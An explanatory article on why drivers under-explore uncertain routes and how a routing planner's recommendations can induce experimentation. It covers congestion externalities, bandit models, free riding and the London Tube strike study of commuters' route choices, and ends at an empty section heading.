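# Why drivers under-explore uncertain roads, and how a planner's recommendations can get them to experiment

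## Two roads, one of them uncertain

Incentivised exploration is a topic in game theory and information economics. It concerns people who choose for themselves among options of uncertain quality, such as restaurants, doctors or roads, and how someone who gathers their experiences can persuade enough of them to try what nobody has tried yet. After a flood or a long closure, drivers may not know whether a route is clear until someone drives it. That driver may lose an hour, while everyone who travels later learns the answer without taking that risk, so each driver would rather somebody else went first.

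*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) names the navigation app Waze as one organisation that could persuade drivers to experiment. Such an app can recommend a route and observe how the trip went, but it cannot force drivers to follow the recommendation. In models of road traffic, this organisation is called the planner, and its goal is to minimise the total travel time of all drivers.

The smallest model of the whole problem has two roads. Forty drivers make the same trip at the same time, and each picks one road. The safe road takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every car on it, and all the drivers know this. The risky road is in either good or bad condition. It takes 0.9 minutes per car if it is good and 150 minutes per car if it is bad. These numbers come from an example in Meigs, Parise, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu (2020), *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing*. They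 keep the arithmetic short but are not realistic, since a lone driver on the good road arrives in 54 seconds and two cars on the bad road take five hours each.

### When everyone knows the road is good

Suppose for the moment that all forty drivers know the risky road is good. If they all stayed on the safe road, each would need 50 minutes, and a driver who switched alone would take under a minute. So drivers switch, and the risky road slows down as they do.

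Drivers stop switching when 26 cars are on the good road and 14 are on the safe one. The good road then takes 23.4 minutes and the safe road 24. A driver who left the safe road would be the 27th car on the good road and would need 24.3 minutes. A driver going the other way would need 25. Game theorists call this division an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching alone. The total travel time is 26 × 23.4 + 14 × 24 = 944.4 driver-minutes.

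The drivers could do better as a group. The table shows how travel times change as cars move from the safe road to the good one.

| Cars on the good road | Minutes on the good road | Minutes on the safe road | Total driver-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | 2,000 |
| 23 | 20.7 | 27 | 935.1 |
| 24 | 21.6 | 26 | 934.4 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 25 | 937.5 |
| 26 | 23.4 | 24 | 944.4 |
| 27 | 24.3 | 23 | 955.1 |

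The social optimum is 24 cars on the good road, which gives the smallest total travel time, 934.4 driver-minutes. This division does not last if drivers choose for themselves, because the 16 drivers on the safe road need 26 minutes and can see that the other road is faster.

When 24 of the forty drivers are on the good road, a driver who switches to it from the safe road cuts their trip from 26 minutes to 22.5, saving 3.5 minutes. The switch slows the 24 drivers already on the good road by 0.9 minutes each, or 21.6 minutes in total, and speeds up the 15 who remain on the safe road by a minute each. Together, the forty drivers lose 3.1 minutes. The next driver also gains by moving, saving 1.6 minutes, but the group loses another 6.9.

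Economists call this kind of effect an externality, meaning that one person's decision helps or harms others who had no say in it. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives a formula for it. If a road with x cars takes t(x) minutes, one more car spends t(x) minutes on the road and adds roughly x · t′(x) minutes to the trips of the others, where t′(x) is the rate at which the road slows down per extra car. The marginal cost is the sum of these two terms. Selfish drivers spread out until t(x) is equal on both roads, whereas at the social optimum the marginal costs are equal. With n cars on the good road, equal travel times mean 0.9n = 50 − n, or n ≈ 26.3, and equal marginal costs mean 1.8n = 90 − 2n, or n ≈ 23.7. These round to the 26 and 24 in the table.

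The usual measure of the harm from selfish choice is the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time under selfish choice divided by the total at the social optimum. Here it is 944.4 / 934.4, or about 1.01. Boyles and colleagues prove that it never exceeds 4/3, however large the network, when every road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic and each car is a negligible part of the flow. The ratio reaches 4/3 on a pair of roads where one always takes a minute and the other takes a minute only if everybody uses it. On models of real cities the gap is much smaller, typically a few percent in studies of Istanbul and Chicago. The 4/3 bound need not hold when travel times don't rise in a straight line, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large if they grow without limit as a road nears capacity.

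Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist, used the two-road example in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), with carts instead of cars. Left alone, the carts spread out until both roads are equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off the crowded road might help those who remain a great deal and slow the other road only a little, and a well-chosen tax on the crowded road would bring that about. Because of this passage, economists often credit Pigou with inventing the congestion charge. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou was instead using the roads to illustrate his argument that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, which is false as a general claim. After criticism from Allyn Young and Frank Knight, Pigou dropped the roads from later editions, and transport economists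 revived them only in the 1950s.

When travel times rise linearly with the number of cars, according to *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), the right toll on each road is the slope of its travel time multiplied by the number of cars there at the social optimum. This equals the delay that one more car imposes on the rest. The toll is 0.9 × 23.7, or about 21.3 minutes' worth of money, on the good road and 16.3 on the safe road. Everyone has to take one road or the other, so only the difference of 5 minutes affects the choice, and it leads exactly 24 cars to settle on the good road. In that paper's own two-route example, commuters who learn patiently over many trips without tolls end up equalising their private travel times and still overcrowd one route.

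To set the toll, though, the planner must know the slope, which on a road in unknown condition could be either 0.9 or 150.

### When nobody knows

Now suppose the forty drivers do not know the road's condition. They share a belief about it. The prior, written p, is the probability they all put on the risky road being good before anyone has looked. A driver deciding whether to take the road weighs the two possible travel times by their probabilities. With n cars on the risky road, the expected travel time is

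n × (0.9p + 150(1 − p)) = n × (150 − 149.1p) minutes.

At even odds, a lone driver expects the trip to take 75.45 minutes. At p = 0.9, the expected time is 15.81 minutes, 15 of which come from the one-in-ten chance that the road is bad. The actual trip takes less than a minute if the road is good and two and a half hours if it is bad.

Because of that gap, one car is enough to test the road. Travel time in this model depends only on the road's condition and the number of cars, with no noise from weather or breakdowns, so after a single trip the probability that the road is good is either 1 or 0. Sending a second car at the same time would add no information, and if the road were bad, it would double the travel time for both cars from 150 minutes to 300.

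Real trips are noisier, and a slow one may only mean a stalled lorry. Slivkins treats the noisy case, in which each try of an option gives a random result around a fixed average. With results scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average of n tries is very likely to fall within √(2 log T / n) of the true average, where T is the total number of rounds. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many tries. The model assumes that one car is enough, which is the least experimentation possible, so a planner on real roads would need more volunteers.

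If drivers know the uncertain road is bad, they all stay on the safe road and spend a total of 2,000 driver-minutes, which the planner could not improve on. If they know it is good, they split 26 to 14 between the roads and spend 944.4. So when the road is good and nobody finds out, the group wastes 1,055.6 driver-minutes on every trip, compared with the 10 it loses to overcrowding when everyone knows the road is good. The size of this gap depends heavily on the extreme numbers in the example.

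Learning about the uncertain road can also lose time. Statisticians and computer scientists study the trade-off between exploitation, which uses what one already knows, and exploration, which risks a loss to learn more. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, a gambler in front of several slot machines who learns about a machine only by playing it. Early work on it came from the design of medical trials. Forty drivers on the safe road are exploiting. If one of them explores and the road is bad, that driver loses 100 minutes while the other 39 save a minute each on a slightly emptier safe road, so the group loses 61 driver-minutes, once. If the road is good, the group saves 88.1 driver-minutes on that trip and 1,055.6 on each later one, provided that everyone hears the news and the road stays good. Even at p = 0.1, a single later trip is enough to make exploring worthwhile for the group,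 because the expected loss is 0.9 × 61, about 55 driver-minutes, and the expected gain is 0.1 × (88.1 + 1,055.6), about 114. A gambler facing these odds would explore, since the same person bears the losses and keeps the gains. The driver who would have to explore instead compares an expected trip of 135 minutes on the uncertain road with one of 50 on the safe road.

In this literature, experimenting means taking the risky road when one expects it to be slower, so that its condition becomes known. The driver who does this is the experimenter. Once p is high enough, drivers take the risky road without prompting, and the threshold depends on who will hear what they find.

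It also depends on how much drivers care about later trips. A myopic driver compares only the roads' expected travel times for the current trip. Other drivers also count the next trip's travel time, weighted by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.8, saving ten minutes on the next trip is worth as much as saving eight on this one.

### Who sees what

Persuasion is possible because the planner knows more than any single driver. Meigs and colleagues assume that the planner learns the experimenter's travel time from GPS traces or from truthful reports. Existing apps work in a broadly similar way. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (2025) notes that users of services such as Waze and Google Maps learn the state of the roads themselves and pass it on. Lau (2020), a product manager, writes in *Google Maps 101* that the service combines aggregate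 location data from people who are navigating, historical traffic patterns, drivers' reports of incidents, and information from local governments about closures and speed limits.

Drivers get much less information back. Lau mentions a route, whether traffic along it is heavy, and estimated travel and arrival times. Drivers do not see the individual trips behind the estimate. In the models, drivers know the travel-time formulas, the prior p and how the planner makes recommendations. Apart from their own experience, they learn about earlier trips only through what the planner tells them.

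In Lau's example, Google Maps helps a single driver by steering them around a jam on the way to a doctor's appointment. The planner in the models is responsible for all forty drivers and would sometimes like to send one of them the slow way. Slivkins grants that the organisation in the planner's position would often be a for-profit company, and assumes that its goal is still close to the public's. For a routing app, that is more a convenient assumption than an established fact.

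A planner can share what the experimenter found with everyone, which is called full information, or leave it known only to the experimenter, which is called private information. A recommendation scheme falls between these extremes. It is a rule, announced in advance, for whom to send to which road given what the planner knows. Drivers can ignore recommendations, so each one has to meet an obedience constraint, which requires that a driver who gets it does at least as well by following it as by deviating. A scheme that meets all of its obedience constraints is incentive compatible. The planner may want one driver in forty to test a doubtful road, but if that driver can work out from the recommendation that they are the one testing it, they will take the safe road.

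## Why a driver passes up the uncertain road

This refusal can happen even with one driver at a time. *Recommending Paths* (Li, Courcoubetis and Duan, 2018) models a single driver going from A to B in each period, so there is no congestion. The safe road is equally good for every driver. The risky road switches between good and bad condition as a Markov chain, so its next condition depends only on its current one and on chance. Each driver who takes it reports whether they ran into a hazard, such as black ice or poor visibility. Hazards are more common when the road is bad, but a driver can hit one on a good road or miss them on a bad one. So, unlike with the forty drivers, one trip can't establish the road's condition for certain.

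Suppose a hazard delays a driver by 100 minutes and a clear trip causes no delay, leaving out ordinary driving time. Hazards occur on nine trips in ten on a bad road and one in ten on a good road, so the average delay is 90 minutes on a bad road and 10 on a good one. The safe road's delay is 50 minutes. The road keeps its condition from one trip to the next with probability 0.9, and δ is also 0.9. Apart from the scale, Li and colleagues use these values in one of their numerical examples.

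### What a trip tells the next driver

From here on, p is based on every report so far. Suppose p is 0.3 before the current trip. The planner updates it in two steps.

The first step is to use the report to update the probability that the uncertain road is good. The probability of a good road and a hazard is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the probability of a bad road and a hazard is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. After a hazard, the road is therefore good with probability 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05. After a clear trip, the probability is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. If the driver took the safe road, there is no report and the probability stays at 0.3.

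The second step accounts for the chance that the road changes before the next driver sets out. A good road stays good with probability 0.9 and a bad one turns good with probability 0.1, so every estimate moves part of the way back towards one half.

| What happened on this trip | Chance, if a driver takes the risky road | p just after the trip | p for the next driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
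| Clear trip | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Nobody drove it | – | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The average of the first two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.34, the same value p moves to when nobody drives the road. Driving the road therefore leaves the next driver's estimate the same on average as if nobody had driven it, but spreads it out, to 0.14 or 0.74. The spread is useful because the next driver can act differently in the two cases.

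### When the optimal policy takes the worse-looking road

A myopic driver expects the risky road to cost 90 − 80p minutes and takes it if that is no more than 50, which means when p is at least 0.5. The planner minimises the total over all trips, discounted by δ from each trip to the next. Call the smallest achievable total V(p). It satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits a long problem into the cost of the present trip and the best that can follow it. V(p) is the smaller of these two amounts:

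- risky road: 90 − 80p + δ × [h × V(p after a hazard) + (1 − h) × V(p after a clear trip)]
- safe road: 50 + δ × V(p after no trip)

Here h is the chance of a hazard, 0.9 − 0.8p. Subtracting one line from the other gives the planner's rule. The planner sends the driver to the risky road when the extra cost now, 40 − 80p, is no more than

δ × [V(p after no trip) − h × V(p after a hazard) − (1 − h) × V(p after a clear trip)].

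This term is the value of information, which is never negative. If a coin toss decides which of two values p takes, a planner who hears the result can always ignore it, so hearing it cannot raise the expected cost. A driver's report gives the planner the same kind of information. Li and colleagues prove that the optimal policy therefore takes the risky road whenever a myopic driver would.

The optimal policy sometimes sends a driver down the risky road when a myopic driver would avoid it. At p = 0.45, the risky road takes 54 minutes on average and the safe road takes 50, so a myopic driver chooses the safe road. If this driver does so, p rises only to 0.46 and the next driver also avoids the risky road. If this driver takes the risky road instead, there is a 46 per cent chance of a clear trip, which would raise p to 0.80 and cut the next driver's expected time on that road to about 26 minutes.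 The expected saving on the next trip is 11 minutes, or 10 after discounting. This exceeds the 4 extra minutes this driver can expect to spend, so the optimal policy chooses the risky road.

Showing drivers the planner's information does not persuade them to take the uncertain road. If they can see past reports, they can work out p themselves, and each then compares 54 with 50. Li and colleagues point out that every trip is then the same as if the planner had been myopic. They class Waze and Google Maps as myopic because these services suggest whichever path currently has the lowest estimated cost. Drivers have no reason to reject such suggestions.

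Intuitively, the optimal policy should have the same form as the myopic one, choosing the risky road when p is above a single cut-off and the safe road when it is below, but with a lower cut-off. This is surprisingly hard to prove. Li and colleagues prove it when δ(2q − 1) is below 2/3, where q is the chance that the road keeps its condition from one trip to the next. That covers every road with q up to 5/6 and every discount factor below 2/3, but not the example above, where the product is 0.72. For the remaining cases the cut-off is a conjecture, which held at every point on a very fine grid of parameter values that they checked numerically.

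Noise in the reports makes it hard to prove that the best policy has a cut-off. For a related problem about choosing radio channels, *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) gives a full proof when one look reveals the condition exactly. The value of looking is then a straight line in p and the value of not looking is a curve that bends one way, so it is easy to control how often they cross. With noisy reports, both are curves. *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits* (Meshram and Manjunath, 2016) proves only an approximate cut-off in general and an exact one in special cases. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026) studies a version in which success proves the condition good but failure proves nothing, and for one range of cut-offs it has strong numerical evidence but no proof. This gap matters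 little for drivers, because the value of information is positive whatever shape the policy has, and the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, hiding past reports from drivers, does not need the conjecture.

### How much myopia can cost

In the worst case, reports are perfect and the risky road is probably fast but could be very slow. It takes 100 minutes when bad and no time when good. It is bad with probability 0.1, and its condition hardly ever changes. The safe road takes 9.9 minutes, so the risky road is 0.1 minutes slower on average, at 10 minutes.

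Myopic drivers never try the uncertain road, so every trip has a cost of 9.9, and with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the discounted total is 9.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 99. If the first driver tries the uncertain road, that trip has an expected cost of 10. The road is good with probability 0.9, in which case every later trip has zero cost; otherwise everyone takes the safe road from the second trip on. The expected discounted total is then 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 99, or about 18.9, so myopia makes the total cost about 5.2 times as high.

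Make the bad condition rarer, and keep the safe road one per cent cheaper than the average risky trip, and the ratio climbs.

| Chance that the road is bad | Safe road, minutes | Total if nobody looks | Total if the first driver looks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 99 | 18.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 1.09 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.101 | 9.8 |

As the chance goes to zero, the ratio tends to 9.9, or to 10 if the one per cent gap also closes. The limit of 10 is the price of anarchy, 1/(1 − δ), that Li and colleagues prove for myopic drivers with shared reports. It is 2 at δ = 0.5 and 100 at δ = 0.99.

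The paper's proof uses the same kind of example, except that it fixes the cost of the safe road and raises the cost of the bad one. Putting the first row's numbers into its formula gives 18.91, which matches the sum above. The formula also shows that the ratio depends heavily on how rarely the road changes condition. If it changes once in a hundred trips, a planner who uses the road until the first bad trip and then gives up on it has a cost of about 33, and the ratio falls to 3. The proof therefore has to let the changes become rare first, and only then shrink the chance that the road starts out bad.

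Li and colleagues also prove that the myopic policy's total cost is never more than 1/(1 − δ) times the optimal policy's. When the myopic driver takes the safe road, the optimal policy's total is at least the cost of one safe trip, because neither road has a lower cost on that trip. The myopic total is at most the cost of taking the safe road forever, which is 1/(1 − δ) times the cost of one safe trip. When the myopic driver takes the risky road, the optimal policy does too, so both have the same cost on that trip and the same argument applies to the next one.

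The ratio of 10 is far above 4/3, the limit on the harm from crowding when travel times rise linearly with traffic, but it depends on counting a clear trip as taking no time. Adding 20 minutes of ordinary driving to every trip in the first row makes the totals 299 and 219, a ratio of less than 1.4, although the minutes lost are the same. For a planner, the absolute loss is probably the better guide, and the price of anarchy is best read as a proof that sharing reports does not by itself keep the loss small.

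Sharing reports does help. Without them, drivers can only go by the long-run average, under which the risky road is bad half the time. They would expect to lose 50 minutes on it and would stay on the safe road forever, even if the risky road started in good condition and remained good for years. Li and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is infinite in this case.

The first driver in the example gives up a tenth of a minute, and the drivers who follow save about 80 minutes between them. Economists call this effect an information externality. Unlike the congestion externality, it helps other people, so too few drivers try the road.

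### Drivers with no tomorrow

In this model, each driver cares about a single trip. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* identifies this as a main difference from its own model, in which drivers are forward-looking. Passing up the uncertain road is not a mistake for a driver who makes only one trip, since there is no later trip on which to use what they would learn.

Such drivers can stay ignorant of some roads indefinitely, even when they share what they learn. In *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games* (Wu and Amin, 2019), myopic travellers repeatedly choose routes while an information system broadcasts everything their trips reveal. Their beliefs settle, and they learn the true travel cost of every road they use. They may never learn the cost of the other roads, so traffic may never divide as it would if they knew the cost of every road.

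Random variation in traffic can lead drivers to try the uncertain road. Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020), in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games*, assume that new drivers replace the old ones in every period, so nobody has a reason to experiment for the sake of later trips. If the same number of drivers turns up each time, the same equilibrium repeats and the unused road stays unused. If the number varies at random, a busy day can push some drivers onto it. Had 66 drivers turned up in the forty-driver example, the safe road would have taken 76 minutes, slightly more than a lone driver expects on the risky road at even odds, and one of them would have tried the risky road to save time. Macault and colleagues prove that, with such variation, drivers eventually choose routes as if they knew the truth, provided that travel times grow without limit, that traffic can come close to the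 network's capacity, and that the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side. With other layouts, this learning can fail because some roads empty out when traffic is heaviest.

### Drivers who wait for somebody else

Patience mostly solves under-exploration when there is only one driver. When there are several, each has a second reason not to try the uncertain road, because someone else might try it.

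*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the gambler's problem of choosing between a safe and a risky slot machine to many players who can watch one another. What any player learns, all learn, so information is a public good and each player is tempted to let the others do the experimenting, which economists call free riding. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) solves a simpler version with explicit formulas. Each player divides their time between a safe option with a steady payoff and a risky one that is either good for all players or bad for all. If the risky option is good, it pays lump sums at random times, and if it is bad, it never pays. The first lump sum therefore proves to everyone that the option is good, and everyone grows more pessimistic as time passes without one.

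Players should give up on a risky option when the probability that it is good falls below a cut-off, which depends on who is deciding. Suppose a good risky option pays twice as much on average as the safe one, and its lump-sum payoffs arrive at a rate equal to the players' discount rate. A myopic player gives up below 1/2. A patient player acting alone continues until 1/3, because a success would also bring later benefits. N players who maximize their combined payoff continue until 1/(N + 2), which is 1/42 for forty players.

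In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, forty patient, self-interested players stop experimenting once they think the probability that the uncertain option is good has fallen to 1/3. This cut-off does not depend on the number of players. Starting from even odds, they will fail to discover a good option half the time, whereas a cooperating group would miss it about one time in 41. They also experiment slowly, because each player starts to ease off before the cut-off in the hope that the others will find the answer.

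Keller and colleagues explain the result as follows. If the players change roles only a finite number of times, somebody must be the last to experiment. Nobody will experiment after that player, who therefore has nothing to gain from the others and stops exactly where a person alone would stop. Everybody else can foresee this. In other equilibria, the players take ever shorter turns, so that no turn is the last one. The total amount of experimenting can then come close to what a cooperating group would do, but it still happens too slowly.

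Bolton and Harris identified an opposing incentive, which they called the encouragement effect. If one person's exploration turns up good news, others will explore more, and the first person will learn from them. The effect requires news that arrives gradually. In the model of Keller and colleagues, one success settles the question, so the first explorer has nothing left to learn from those who follow, and the effect disappears. Road reports fall between these cases. The first driver to reach a flooded underpass can see the flooding, but it may take dozens of trips to tell that a route is slightly slower.

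The results assume that players act only on the current probability and cannot punish one another for shirking. A small group who know each other might do better by threatening to stop contributing, but that is hard to imagine among strangers on a ring road. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes a model by Bonatti and Hörner in which members of a team cannot see each other's effort. Free riding makes them procrastinate as well as work less, and making effort easier to see does not necessarily help.

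Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, ran the game with human subjects and found choices consistent with strategic free riding. The subjects' behavior was less orderly than in the theory. They switched often, did not keep to clean cut-offs, and sometimes one of them kept experimenting alone.

### The daily commuter

One objection is that most traffic consists of people who use the same roads repeatedly. A commuter who drives the same route every morning benefits many times from what she discovers, so she may have enough reason to explore on her own.

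We can test this objection on the worst-case example. The risky road still takes either 0 or 100 minutes and the safe road 9.9, but now a single trip on the risky road reveals its condition permanently. Let p be the chance that it takes 0 minutes. A driver making only one trip takes the risky road if p is above 0.90. A commuter on her own with δ = 0.9 tries it if p is above 0.48. With δ = 0.99, which is closer to how a real person values next week's trips, she tries it if p is above 0.08. To this extent the objection is right, and the price of anarchy for myopic drivers has little bearing on her.

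A driver's reason to try the uncertain road weakens once other commuters can hear what she finds. Suppose p = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. Trying the road today takes her 20 minutes on average, and her discounted total is 37.8 minutes, against 99 if nobody ever tries it. But if she expects a colleague to try it tomorrow, her total falls to 34.9 if she waits. She would not wait two days, since that would bring her total to 41.3. Her colleagues face the same choice, so each of them would also rather wait if someone else will try the road tomorrow.

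With forty commuters, there is an equilibrium in which each tries the uncertain road with a probability of about 1.2 per cent each day. The chance that at least one of them tries it is then about 38 per cent a day, so it takes between two and three days on average before anyone does. Each commuter's expected total is 37.8 minutes, the same as if she had no colleagues, because waiting for one another uses up the whole benefit of having 39 other people to learn from. If they had drawn lots on the first morning to decide who would try the road, the average would have been 28 minutes.

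Free riding only delays the discovery here, but at lower odds the information externality prevents it altogether. Forty commuters acting together would want one of them to try the uncertain road whenever p is above about 0.025. At δ = 0.9, no single commuter will try it when p is below 0.48, even if she is sure that nobody else will, because she considers only her own later trips, which are a fortieth of the trips that stand to gain.

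The objection also holds only if the road's condition lasts. If the road keeps its condition only nine times in ten, even a commuter who knows it was clear this morning expects to lose 10 minutes on it tomorrow, compared with 9.9 on the safe road. So she has no reason to explore it, and a planner has no reason to ask her to. Her own reason to explore is strongest for a lasting change, such as a new bypass, and weaker for ice or an accident, which may be gone before she can use what she learned.

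This assumes that a good road stays fast however many people use it. If her colleagues hear that it is clear and follow her onto it the next morning, they slow it down, and she loses part of her reward for going first.

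## Evidence that travellers try too few routes

A commuter on a network that hardly changes has a strong reason of her own to explore, since she can use a better route every working day for years. It is hard to tell whether commuters act on this reason, because nobody can observe how long their trips would have taken on routes they never tried. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, got around this problem by studying a London Underground strike that pushed many passengers onto unfamiliar routes for two days. If those passengers had already been using their best routes, they would all have gone back to them once the trains were running again.

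### The strike and the travel cards

The strike, on 5 and 6 February 2014, closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time and stopped all trains on three lines. Service was back to normal by the morning of 7 February. Most passengers touch in and out with a smart card, so the operator, Transport for London, knows where and when each journey begins and ends, but not where the passenger changes trains. Larcom and colleagues obtained these records for the four weeks around the strike and kept the 18,113 cardholders who took the Tube between 7 and 10 in the morning on every normal working day and on at least one strike day. They defined each person's usual journey as the pair of stations used most often before the strike. The average commuter had made that journey about 84 per cent of the time.

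*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, is a later version of the 2015 working paper, with the same main conclusions and a larger sample. Ormerod's newspaper column about the published paper, *Mind the gap*, gives the sample as nearly 100,000 commuters. *Striking Evidence* (Beestermöller, Jessen-Thiesen and Sandkamp, 2023) describes the paper's main result as up to 5 per cent of commuters changing their route permanently. The working paper has a similar figure, and its detailed estimates show where that figure comes from.

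Larcom and colleagues used difference in differences. They measured the change in behaviour among commuters whom the strike had forced off their usual route and subtracted the change among everybody else, which removes anything that affected all commuters alike. Card records do not show who was forced off their route, so they tried three definitions. The first counts everybody who deviated from their usual journey during the strike, and the second counts everybody whose usual first or last station closed. The third counts everybody whose journey took much more or much less time than normal on the strike days, with three cut-offs for "much".

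The table gives the working paper's estimates in percentage points.

| Who counts as forced | Fall in use of the old journey, comparison group | Extra fall, forced group | Extra switchers among commuters who had never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the usual journey during the strike | 1.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Usual first or last station closed | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
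| Journey time changed by a factor of 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of 2 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Adding the two middle columns gives the fall in the forced group's use of its old journey, which is 5.5 to 6.8 points under every definition. The choice of definition mainly affects the figures for the comparison group.

Larcom and colleagues prefer the top row because only there is the comparison group's change close to zero. The network was the same after the strike as before it, so people the strike had not affected had no reason to change. The researchers take the larger falls in the other rows as a sign that some forced commuters ended up in the comparison group. If only end stations count, for example, that group would include someone whose two end stations stayed open but whose interchange closed.

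The 1.1 could overstate the strike's effect. The usual journey is defined as the one each person made most often before the strike, so its share will tend to fall afterwards even if the strike had no effect, and to fall most among people who vary their trips anyway. Commuters who kept to their usual journey throughout the strike are probably the steadiest people in the sample, so some of the gap between them and everyone else may have nothing to do with the strike.

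Station closures do not have this problem, because a station closes regardless of how steady its passengers are. Their weakness is that the data don't show where passengers change trains. The working paper also checks for this by looking at commuters who start and finish on the same line, and so seldom change trains. Among them, the closure definition gives an extra fall of 2.1 points, which is probably the cleanest estimate in the paper.

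The last column of the table is also less affected by the problem of steadiness. It covers only the 6,946 people who had made the identical journey every morning before the strike, and counts those who made a different one on Friday 14 February, the last working day in the records. By these estimates, the strike changed the journeys of between 1.2% and 5.4% of commuters. The authors believe the true figure is near 5.4%, the highest of the five estimates.

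### From a new route to a better one

The inference that commuters who switched had been on the wrong route relies on what economists call revealed preference. After the strike, the old route was available again on the same terms, so a commuter who stayed on the new one presumably preferred it. The new route was also available before the strike, so she could have found it earlier.

A commuter might also stay with a new route because she has got used to it. Larcom and colleagues reply that two days is too short for a habit to form, and that many commuters went on trying alternatives for some days before they settled. The choices of one commuter, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, look much more like comparing routes than like habit. This person started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two stations, and finally kept to Elverson Road.

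A harder case is a commuter who has two equally good routes and could switch between them without gaining anything. Travel times help a little with this case. In the top row, the forced group's time on public transport fell by about 1 per cent relative to the comparison group, or some 20 seconds on an average trip of 32 minutes. More than half of that difference arose because the comparison group's trips got slower, and the forced group's own trips became only about 10 seconds shorter. The authors regard the time saving as a lower bound on the benefit, because a new route may also be less crowded or end in a nicer walk, which card records do not capture.

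The researchers suggest that travellers missed better routes partly because the Tube map is not drawn to scale. They cite Guo's calculation that the correlation between real and mapped distances is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are 260 metres apart, yet many passengers pay to ride between them. To test whether the map mattered, the researchers compared the true and mapped distances of all the stations within 2 kilometres of each station, and scored each area by how badly the two matched. They then tested whether commuters who had been forced to change stations were less likely to go back to their old ones in badly mapped areas.

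Most versions of the test support the prediction. Of the twelve estimates, seven are negative, as predicted, and statistically significant at the 10 per cent level or better, including all four that use station closures. Three of the other five are positive. The map's distortion also tends to grow with distance from central London, so the estimates may reflect some other feature of the suburbs.

Passengers also cannot read train speeds off the map. Average speeds between stations range from 15 km/h on the Hammersmith & City line to 47 km/h on the Waterloo & City. Commuters on slow lines were more likely to change routes after being forced off them, though this result is weaker and disappears under the closure definition.

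### What one try would have to cost

Missing a better route is not necessarily a mistake. Trying routes takes effort, and a sensible person stops looking at some point. The authors therefore ask how costly a try would have to be for the commuters' behaviour to make sense, using a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1979. A person should go on trying new options until

c = ∫ (x − z) dF(x), taken over all x above z,

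where c is the cost of one try, z is the value of the present route, x is the value of the most attractive untried one, and F describes how likely each value of x is. The right-hand side is the expected improvement. Outcomes worse than z do not enter it, because the person can always go back.

The authors take the expected improvement to be the average gain of 20 seconds each way, or 40 seconds a day. They value time using research on life satisfaction by Stutzer and Frey, who equate 44 minutes of daily commuting with about 35 per cent of monthly income. For a Londoner taking home about £26,000 a year, 40 seconds a day is then worth between £11 and £12 a month. Over four years, leaving out weekends and discounting at 4 per cent a year, this comes to about £380. A commuter who was searching sensibly would have needed more than £380 to try the alternative for a single day, a sum the authors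 find implausibly high.

The £380 figure is uncertain. Forty seconds a day for four years comes to about eleven and a half hours, so £380 implies a value of around £33 an hour, roughly two and a half times average take-home pay. Valuing the time at take-home pay instead gives a sum nearer £145. If only the forced group's own saving of 10 seconds counts, it falls to around £75. Travellers may also have to try several routes before they find a good one. Ormerod, reporting the published version, mentions 13 possible ways from Waterloo to King's Cross.

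Even £75 is a lot for one possibly slower morning, so the argument still holds, but by a much smaller margin. The authors also softened their claim. In 2015 they called search costs an unlikely explanation, and in 2017 they wrote that search costs "alone" were unlikely to explain the behaviour. They suggest that commuters are too pessimistic about untried routes and settle for one that is good enough.

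They also estimate whether the time saved after the strike outweighed the time lost during it. The strike lengthened the average trip in the forced group by 4.5 minutes each way. If about 5 per cent of the group found a better route and used it for four years, those people would need to save at least 37 seconds a day to make up for the whole group's lost time. The average saving across the whole group, including the 95 per cent who found no better route, was already 40 seconds, so the authors conclude that the strike made the network more efficient.

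This conclusion depends on the savings lasting. Each forced commuter lost about 18 minutes over the two days, which takes 27 working days to recover at 40 seconds a day, but the records cover only six working days after the strike. Some of the 40 seconds probably has another source, because if 5 per cent of the group produced all of it, each of them would have saved more than 13 minutes a day, about a fifth of their time on the network. The estimate also excludes people who stayed at home on both strike days, whose losses may have been larger.

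### Rails, roads and other disruptions

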